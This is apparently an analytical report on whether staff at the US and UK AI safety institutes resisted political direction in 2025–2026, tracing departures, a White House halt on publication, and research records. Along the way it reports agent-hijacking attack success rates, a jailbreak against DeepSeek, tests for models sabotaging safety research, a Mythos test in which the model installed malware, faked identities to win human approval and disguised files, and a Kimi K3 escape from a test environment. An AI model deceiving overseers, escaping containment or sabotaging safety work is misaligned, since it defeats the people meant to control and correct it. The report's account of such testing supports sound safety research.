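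His replacement, Chris Fall, had a more conventional background for the job. Fall had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Energy, where he ran the Office of Science during Trump's first term (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was advising the deputy commerce secretary immediately before he took over the institute, so the department's leaders already knew him and could install him quickly.

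On 20 July 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. But according to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

This account has some merit. Fall took over in a hurry after Burns's removal, and departments often fill a gap with an adviser from the deputy secretary's office. Raman was sworn in only on 30 June, so if he did spend several weeks reviewing candidates, the search began almost as soon as he arrived and before Fall's departure became public.

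But press reports called Fall the director, while the department gave Raman the title of acting director when he took over the duties. The department also had no permanent successor ready. It expected to name one "in the coming weeks", but almost 16 weeks later the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant. A temporary appointment can end early for many reasons, including a quarrel.

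The claim that the White House forced Fall out has weaker support. It comes from a letter that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna first writes that Fall "resigned", but later refers to public reporting that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Two of the articles he cites, from Transformer and the *Wall Street Journal*, appeared before Fall resigned, so they could not have reported why he left. "Abruptly ousted" may be careless drafting.

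None of Fall's reported statements suggest that he left in protest, though it is conceivable because he left about six weeks after the White House restricted the institute's publications. Even if he did leave in protest, he was a manager who had been at the institute for three months, so his resignation would be weak evidence of what its testers thought.

The long vacancy is better evidence about the principals. In Gehlbach's model, staff can bargain only if their leaders lose something when staff leave. The administration left the director's post empty for months, with the head of NIST covering it alongside his main job, so it does not seem to think it loses much when a director leaves. It may be more concerned about losing the people who know how to run the tests.

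### Paul Christiano's changing position

The best known of those people is Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop a method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory, and joined the institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes that job as designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

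Christiano stayed when the presidency changed, but his role seems to have shrunk. NIST's page still listed him as head of AI safety in November 2025, and Transformer gave him the same title in July 2026. In a June 2026 profile, MATS's *Paul Christiano*, he called himself a technical adviser. His own description is probably the most reliable, particularly since NIST's page still used the institute's old name months after Lutnick changed it.

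In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices. The foundation said that he remained a senior technical adviser at the institute and would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The first recusal was close to unavoidable, because federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part in government decisions that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit. The second also covered tests of other companies' models, which could help or harm OpenAI's competitors. After that, he could not do the central part of the job NIST had hired him for.

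By November Christiano may have left the government altogether. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and "previously" head of AI safety at the institute. In June Christiano had described running the Center as a past job, so he had evidently returned to it since. But "previously" would also fit if he had given up the senior post and kept a part-time advisory one. Patel gave no departure date or reason.

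In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a permanent loss of control, and that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acted well. He put the risk at 4% over the next year. In a November interview, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10%, and said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

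He made these arguments as a private citizen and aimed them at companies. He did not criticize the institute's new purpose in them, so it would be a mistake to count him among those who resigned over the redirection. If he was still a federal adviser in November, his call for a pause would be an example of open voice, since he made it while working for an administration with a largely hands-off policy.

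Christiano's move complicates the idea that experts stay in government for influence and leave for money. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official weighs her influence over policy against a higher salary elsewhere. But a seat on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI also offers influence, possibly more than he had at an institute whose tests hardly affected the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. Companies can compete with the government for AI safety specialists on both influence and pay.

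### The research record before June 2026

When Trump took office or soon afterwards, the testers worked mainly on the security of AI agents, tests agreed on with American developers, and evaluations of Chinese models.

The institute's work on AI agents began under Biden. Researchers call it hijacking when an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email it reads. In January 2025, three days before the change of president, the institute published experiments on an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack devised by the staff succeeded 81% of the time.

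The institute continued the same kind of work after its renaming. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In January 2026 the institute asked the public for advice on securing agents, which suggests that staff were not hiding the work. Lutnick's version of the mission includes guidelines on the security of AI systems, so hijacking tests fit it as well as they fit the old one.

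The agreements with developers also remained in place. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024, and the institute later reached others with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section describing the three later agreements from its website without explaining why. But two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that its testing and research were continuing as before.

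Senior officials knew about this work. When the administration was deciding what to do about Mythos, Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. Secretaries and White House aides who ignore the test results may be making a mistake, but they know the testing is happening.

The evaluations of Chinese models were largely the new principals' idea. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the institute to study whether such models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The institute published its first major report on the subject that September, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers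 used a common trick to get round safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as the American ones.

A second DeepSeek evaluation followed on 1 May 2026. Staff used many of the skills they had developed for the old mission, such as testing safeguards and hijacking agents, to produce reports their new principals had requested. Because the two missions overlap in this way, continued testing is poor evidence of resistance.

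### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. It also required the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

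A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those officials, according to the account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid worries that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The institute was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

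Cairncross worked in the White House, and the institute belongs to the Commerce Department, so his authority to give such an instruction is not obvious. Lutnick's reported invitation to him and Michael Kratsios to co-manage the institute would help explain it. According to a senior Commerce official cited by CNA, the invitation came in April, roughly when the White House removed Burns and two months before the halt. If the official was right, Cairncross was acting with the commerce secretary's consent, and staff who disobeyed him would have been defying both him and Lutnick.

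The reported instruction restricted publication but not testing. Principals who wanted the experts' work to end would have had little reason to keep receiving the results. The new classified process could still shrink the institute's role over time by giving the most sensitive cyber work to the NSA and its partners. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work the institute already did.

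Security partly justifies the silence here, because published details can help an attacker. That justification is weaker for reports on a model's overall performance, and weaker still for models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can test those themselves.

### The reports that still appeared

Assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out after the reported halt. The Kimi K3 assessment, published in July, was a preliminary study of cyber capabilities conducted jointly with the UK institute. In the passage Khanna quotes, the testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development".

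If the June order covered every model, the staff twice did what it forbade. In the earlier worked example, forbidden publications were strong evidence of resistance only because they would rarely happen with permission. Here it is easy to imagine that the staff had permission, so their actions are weaker evidence of resistance.

NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment on its own website, where Khanna could still link to it in mid-August. A tester usually cannot publish there alone. Kimi K3 came out in the second half of July, around the time Fall resigned, so Raman, a presidential appointee, was either supervising the institute or running it directly when the assessment appeared. British officials had also agreed to publish. A conspiracy to defy the White House would have needed the cooperation of NIST's press staff, probably its director, and a foreign government.

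The subject matter supports the same conclusion. Lutnick asked for assessments of adversaries' systems in his mission statement, and Trump asked for published evaluations of Chinese models, where appropriate, in his Action Plan. The June order concerned how to handle models that American companies would share in confidence before release. Reports on Chinese models don't raise that problem, and they make American products look better.

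Suppose the initial probability that the staff are resisting is 10%, as in the last row of the earlier table. Suppose also that reports like these would appear with probability 0.5 if the principals allowed an exception for Chinese models, and 0.1 if staff had to get them past everyone without permission. The reports then lower the probability of resistance to about 2%. If the initial probability is 50%, they lower it to about 17%. These probabilities are guesses, but the reports support the defiance explanation only if it was easier to publish an assessment on a government website without permission than to get approval for it.

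An authorised exception is therefore the much more likely explanation. The order may also have been narrower from the start than press coverage suggested. Its exact wording, which has not been made public, could settle the matter, as could a message from Cairncross or Kratsios clearing the reports or complaining about them.

The omission of propaganda results is odder, because the principals had asked for propaganda tests. Khanna wrote that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party messaging in its latest evaluations of Chinese models.

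The Kimi K3 assessment was a preliminary look at cyber capabilities, so propaganda results had no obvious place in it. The testers may also have been short of staff or time. Officials may have judged the findings diplomatically awkward. The Action Plan directed the institute to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", so whoever decides what is appropriate can leave them out and still comply with the plan.

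It is also possible that staff who thought the propaganda tests unscientific quietly dropped them. That would be resistance, although people usually look for staff protecting old work rather than avoiding new work. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Khanna blamed the administration and asked Lutnick whether the institute would test for propaganda in future.

The four questions on the checklist give the following results for each strand of work.

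| Work | Was there a clear order to stop? | Did staff act against it? | Is there evidence of intent? | What happened once principals knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of American companies' models | No, only a halt to publication | No | None | Officials took briefings and let the tests go on |
| Agent-security research | No | No | None | Two other agencies put their names to related guidance in October |
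| Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Possibly, if the June order covered Chinese models | Only if nobody had cleared them | None | NIST kept the Kimi K3 assessment online |
| Propaganda tests | No, the Action Plan called for them | Only if staff dropped them on their own initiative | None | Khanna asked the commerce secretary to explain |

"None" means that no public evidence suggests an intention to defy. If a tester had passed a forbidden result to a friend at another agency, none of these sources would show it, so the table rules out much less about private conduct than about published reports.

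By November the *Associated Press* was saying that the institute had "stopped publishing its research", which was fair for its model assessments but too broad for its other work. The guidance on AI incidents had come out only three weeks earlier, and Scale AI had published results from DualChem, its joint chemistry test with the institute. The partnership was open, so there is no reason to treat it as a way round the order, though a company may be a convenient outlet for an agency that cannot easily publish scores itself.

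In the AP story, two former officials described conversations still going on inside the government and asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. They had already left, so they presumably heard about those conversations from someone still there. If a serving official told them in the hope that a reporter would hear of it, that was a leak and a mild form of quiet resistance, but it may equally have been a chat between former colleagues. The request for anonymity suggests that at least these two thought people still at the institute could suffer for being associated with criticism.

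### Letters from Congress

Congress funds the institute, and its members can ask for things that the staff cannot safely demand. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, was the first to object publicly to the halt. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent copies to Lutnick as well as the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA, among others (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

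Budd, a senator from the president's own party, supported the president's aims on cybersecurity and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the two men to let the institute continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish it "to the extent possible". He argued that public results help other researchers and that the DeepSeek evaluations had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese products. His case was that the halt worked against the administration's stated goals, which is usually more likely to persuade leaders than telling them their goals are wrong.

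The AP says members of Congress asked about the halt in August, which fits Khanna's letter but overlooks Budd's. Khanna's letter was broader and more hostile than Budd's. He asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the removal of the company agreements from the website and the halt to publication. He also asked how the department would measure the danger from Chinese models without a permanent director, and cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. He wanted answers by 1 September.

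Neither letter was binding, because a single senator cannot order an agency to publish and a committee's senior minority member cannot issue a subpoena on his own. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared about a month after Budd wrote and was the sort of report he had asked for, but no public evidence connects his letter with the decision to release it. The administration had wanted reports on Chinese models since 2025.

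The companies had also supported the institute. OpenAI called for strengthening it in the week before the *Journal* reported the halt. Support from a large developer and both parties gives an agency some protection if its leaders consider closing it, but that support did not get the director's post filled or the regular model assessments published.

Congress may soon have more leverage. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to demand documents, including the text of the June order and any record of who cleared the later reports.

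### Closer control from the White House

In October, The Information reported a plan to put three of the institute's senior officials, whom it did not name, under Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. If the rough estimate of 30 staff is right, those three would be a tenth of the institute's people and probably a larger share of its leadership.

A White House official told The Information that the reason for the plan was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. By this account, the obstacle was another part of the administration. Leaders who think career staff are blocking them usually complain about it, as the EPA's spokesperson and the Labor Department's appointees did, but the reports of the plan include no such complaint about the institute's testers.

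People outside the government disagree about whether the closer relationship would harm the work. Critics told the AP that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. The AP also quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, who thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others argued that officials closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money.

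Testers who report directly to presidential advisers could at least brief them before the next decision like the one on Mythos and Fable. They would also find it harder to tell those advisers something unwelcome. An informal reporting line leaves less of a record of who asked for a change, though nobody has reported an instruction to alter a result.

By 20 November the plan had lost Cairncross, one of its two intended supervisors. Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* quotes a source close to the White House who said on 19 November that he had been "fired". A series of technology failures that month had disrupted air travel, banks and government systems. A person familiar with the change told the *Journal* that Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller,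 the new White House chief of staff.

Cairncross's departure, like Fall's, was also described in gentler terms. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026), Axios first described it as amicable and reported that he wanted to leave before a Democratic Senate made it harder to confirm a successor. He publicly praised Trump afterwards. But sources told two news organisations that he was fired, so removal is the better classification, although the administration has not confirmed its reasons.

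None of these accounts mentions the institute. Cairncross's clashes with other officials and with technology companies over how to supervise advanced models might have counted against him, but the outages and his lack of technical background are enough to explain his fall. Nothing supports treating it as a victory for the testers he had told to stop publishing.

Cairncross's departure also does not cancel the instruction. He was one of several officials behind it, and Kratsios, the other intended supervisor, was still in his post. Kirsten Davies, who had been chief information officer at the Defense Department and held senior technology jobs at Unilever and other companies, took over as acting cyber director. She is better equipped than Cairncross to interpret the institute's results, and she can ask for them to be published or leave the instruction as it is.

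## Staffing and continued research at the UK institute

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the UK institute publish a warning that its directors had sent him the day before. Almost six months earlier, the White House had told the American testers to pause their public reports. By November the UK institute had served three prime ministers and replaced several of its leaders, yet it was putting more people and money into research on alignment and loss of control than it had before Peter Kyle renamed it in February 2025.

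### What Kyle dropped, kept and added

The institute's stated goal in 2023 was to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Kyle removed bias from its work and created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, changes announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

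Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in writing to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source. He also recorded loss of control as a concern of the renamed institute, writing that the dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not afford to ignore this.

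| Subject | Before the renaming | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Part of the 2023 goal | Left to other government programmes | Dropped |
| Misinformation and influence | Part of the 2023 goal | Research on how AI can sway people's opinions | Kept in a different form |
| Cyber, chemical and biological dangers | Tests of leading models | Tests of newer models, with help from defence scientists | Kept |
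| Crime | No dedicated team | A joint team with the Home Office | Added |
| Loss of control | Part of the 2023 goal; a team on safety cases, or structured arguments that a system is safe | Separate work on control and alignment, and a large grant programme | Expanded |

The expansion began quickly. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute published a plan covering misuse and loss of control. Its researchers warned that nobody could guarantee that highly capable systems would act as people intended, and that safeguards against misuse were not designed for a model that deliberately subverts them. In May the institute published a research agenda that included models' autonomous behaviour and their power to manipulate opinion, according to the trade association techUK (2025). By June it was recruiting for an "exciting new team" on alignment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led the team's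 research.

Publication dates also suggest growth. The AI Security Institute lists research from October 2024 to June 2026. The listed papers came out on six different days in the four months before the renaming and on 43 in the nearly 16 months after it, a rise from about 1.5 days a month to 2.7. Some of the 2025 papers must have come from studies that began under the old name. But if nine months is enough time to write up and publish a study, the papers from mid-November 2025 onwards mostly reflect newer work, and they came out on 18 different days, also about 2.7 a month. The technical staff had roughly tripled since May 2024, so output per researcher may have fallen.

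The institute's announcements about itself give some idea of the subjects it worked on, which those dates don't show. The AI Security Institute posted 33 of them between September 2023 and February 2026, 21 before the renaming and 12 after. Judging by their titles and one-line summaries, none was about bias. Two of the later 12 dealt with alignment or loss of control, and two with fraud or child abuse images, subjects that none of the earlier 21 mentioned. This count is only rough, because an announcement titled as being about evaluations in general could easily include a study of bias. Still, the institute does not seem to have given bias much prominence even when it was part of the job.

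### The Alignment Project and the in-house studies

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the project's first 60 grants and said new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. If the whole sum went to those 60 grants, they would average £450,000 each. Under its previous grant scheme, on making society more resilient to AI, the institute made 20 awards of up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total.

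Kyle's department launched the project in July 2025 with about £15 million. The backers included British public research funders, the Canadian government's AI safety institute, and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the following February. A minister who wanted to end the project would have to explain the decision to all of them, which gives it some protection independent of the institute's staff.

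The institute's own researchers study the same problem. In November 2025 they reported tests for misalignment on three of Anthropic's Claude models, including an early version of one not yet released (AI Security Institute). In April 2026 they published a study of whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research (AI Security Institute). Developers increasingly use models in that research, so a model that secretly sabotaged it could prevent its own faults from being found.

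A test of Anthropic's Mythos produced more alarming behaviour. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, in August 2026, the model tried to install malicious software and invented fake identities to persuade people to approve its actions. It then rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. Nobody had specifically told the model to do any of this, and the institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting. Researchers remove many of a model's usual restrictions for such tests, so the result does not show how often the public version would behave this way.

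People outside the British government can also stop this work, however determined the institute's staff are, by withholding the models they test. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. That month the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about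 how long any arrangement would last.

### Can announced research be resistance?

The UK institute does its alignment research openly and with ministers' support, so the work is not quiet resistance. Kyle asked for attention to the problem, his department launched the grants, and the institute publishes the results on a government website.

Even with public funding, staff could resist by relabelling a project on bias and paying for it from the new grants. An auditor who suspected this would compare the 60 project descriptions with what the researchers did.

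Kyle said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Its research on human influence comes closest to that subject, because studying how chatbots change people's opinions can raise questions about which opinions chatbots should be allowed to promote. But the institute included this research in its public agenda three months after the renaming, so ministers could have objected. Some of the work has little to do with politics. In April 2026, for example, the institute published a paper finding that sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, depends partly on how users phrase their inputs.

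The four questions on the checklist therefore produce little evidence of defiance:

- **Order to stop.** Kyle told the institute not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. He gave no such instruction about alignment or control.
- **Contrary action.** The institute's announcements contain no sign of new work on bias, though they would be unlikely to reveal a small project.
- **Intent.** The institute publicised its alignment work and advertised for people to do it, which is the opposite of hiding it.
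- **Persistence after discovery.** Ministers knew about the alignment work from the start and the government funded more of it, so it was permitted continuation throughout.

### Who left, and where they went

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since its founding. According to Computer Weekly, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The changes among its senior staff began before the move and continued after it.

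| Date | Who | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oliver Ilott, founding director | Promoted to run AI policy in the parent department on an interim basis | Promotion within government |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist | Announced that he was leaving to start an alignment charity in California, but would stay on as an adviser | Exit, for family reasons by his account |
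| August 2026 | Adam Beaumont, interim director | Returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ | Return to another government post |
| September 2026 | Jade Leung, chief technology officer | Gave up her full-time posts and became vice-chair | Partial exit, for "personal circumstances" |
| October 2026 | Brigit Goebelbecker, strategy principal | Due to take over as head of the Cooperative AI Foundation | Exit, motive unknown |

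Irving gave the fullest explanation. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job to date and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. He wrote that his original reasons for joining still held, including that coordination between AI developers and society was under-resourced, a point he had also made in *Why I joined AISI* in 2024. He stayed on as an adviser and urged other scientists to apply for his job. Someone leaving in protest would be unlikely to do either, though people sometimes cite their families to avoid criticising an employer.

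In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser, and she divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also announced her appointment as security adviser to a government AI taskforce and mentioned a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She stepped back two months after a new prime minister took office and a month after the institute got a new director, so the new prime minister may have wanted his own adviser. The official account gives only the personal reason, and her new posts don't suggest a falling-out.

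All of the alignment tests and grants described above date from Beaumont's time in charge. His appointment had worried some observers, and MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described it as a step towards defence and away from safety. The published research does not support that interpretation, although he may also have expanded secret work with the intelligence agencies that outsiders would never see.

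His successor, Henry de Zoete, had led the work to set up the institute while he was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser (Trendall 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). By choosing him, a Labour government put one of the institute's Conservative-era founders in charge of it. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had worked on safety in the taskforce that became the institute and had most recently led the institute's research teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* presents him as another newcomer.

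The research director, Chris Summerfield, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, were still in post during Beaumont's time, according to a page from the AI Security Institute. The page predates de Zoete's arrival, so it cannot show whether they stayed under him.

### Pay, influence and hidden turnover

A few announcements about senior people don't show how many testers left. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 two years later. To grow that much, it would have needed to hire about 70 people if nobody had left, or about 95 if 25 of the original 30 had gone. Rapid growth is therefore compatible with the loss of most of the early team.

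Calculating a turnover rate would require joining and leaving dates for all staff. Knowing who was on a fixed-term contract would also help, because a researcher whose contract runs out has not resigned. As at the US institute, a lack of news about junior specialists is not evidence that they stayed.

The institute's advert for its alignment team shows how it competes for people. The advert placed the job outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital and technical staff because it required such specialised knowledge, and described the institute as the best place to shape both AI development and government action. This is close to Gailmard and Patty's account of experts who accept influence as part of their compensation, except that the institute also departs from ordinary civil service salaries.

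That offer has attracted at least some people with good alternatives. Xander Davies, a Harvard-educated computer scientist, joined the institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He told the *New York Times*, in a story The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, that companies strengthen their systems after his team reports a problem.

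### Three readings of the continuity

Kyle changed very little at the institute. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth also said the institute had focused on security from the start. Both men had reasons to play down the disruption, but the research record mostly supports them.

Bias is the exception, and the redirection was not mild for a researcher who had joined to study it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut the focus on bias (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address such harms elsewhere. Kyle later pointed to his department's other programmes,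 but a grant competition to reduce bias does not replace testers with early access to the most advanced models.

**The word "security" protected the institute's earlier work.** Kyle announced the new name at a security conference, when the government's main ambition for AI was economic growth. Ministers may find it easier to justify spending on a security threat than on AI safety, which is less familiar. The alignment team appeared within four months of the name change.

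But the new name could only have protected the research if someone was threatening it, and Kyle, the minister with the most power to cut it, was defending it in writing. He was also willing to press an institute whose work he disliked, as when he threatened the Alan Turing Institute's funding that July. Another reason for doubt is that dropping "safety" from the US institute's name did not exempt its testers from the halt on publishing. This explanation would be much stronger with evidence that British officials chose the new name to shield particular projects, such as a draft of the announcement with comments from the institute.

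Staff shaped the new mission from within. When Kyle told Onwurah that models themselves could be dangerous, he cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute had coordinated the interim edition in 2024, and Bengio sits on the institute's advisory board. Institute staff had therefore helped produce the kind of evidence that the minister used to justify their work. Ilott and Leung later took jobs in which they could advise ministers directly.

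Irving's account also supports this explanation. He wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased, because officials who use their freedom to produce results tend to be given more freedom. He said he had seen many examples of technical research informing important policy decisions. He was trying to recruit his successor, so he had a reason to emphasise the good parts, but he admitted that the room for useful government action had seemed to shrink for a while before it grew again.

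Sunak's government included loss of control in the institute's goal in 2023, months before Irving started work. Politicians, rather than staff, chose the subject, but the experts probably had more influence over how to study it and how much to spend on it.

The November 2026 letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, looks like a stronger case of influence. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham repeated that conclusion to a parliamentary committee. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*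 announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

But Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had just forced services at the work and pensions department offline. The letter may have changed his mind or given authoritative support to what he already believed. De Zoete was also a director whom ministers had recently chosen, so his access to the prime minister is weak evidence that a junior tester could get a hearing. A draft of Burnham's G20 plans from before 28 November would help to show what difference the institute's advice made.
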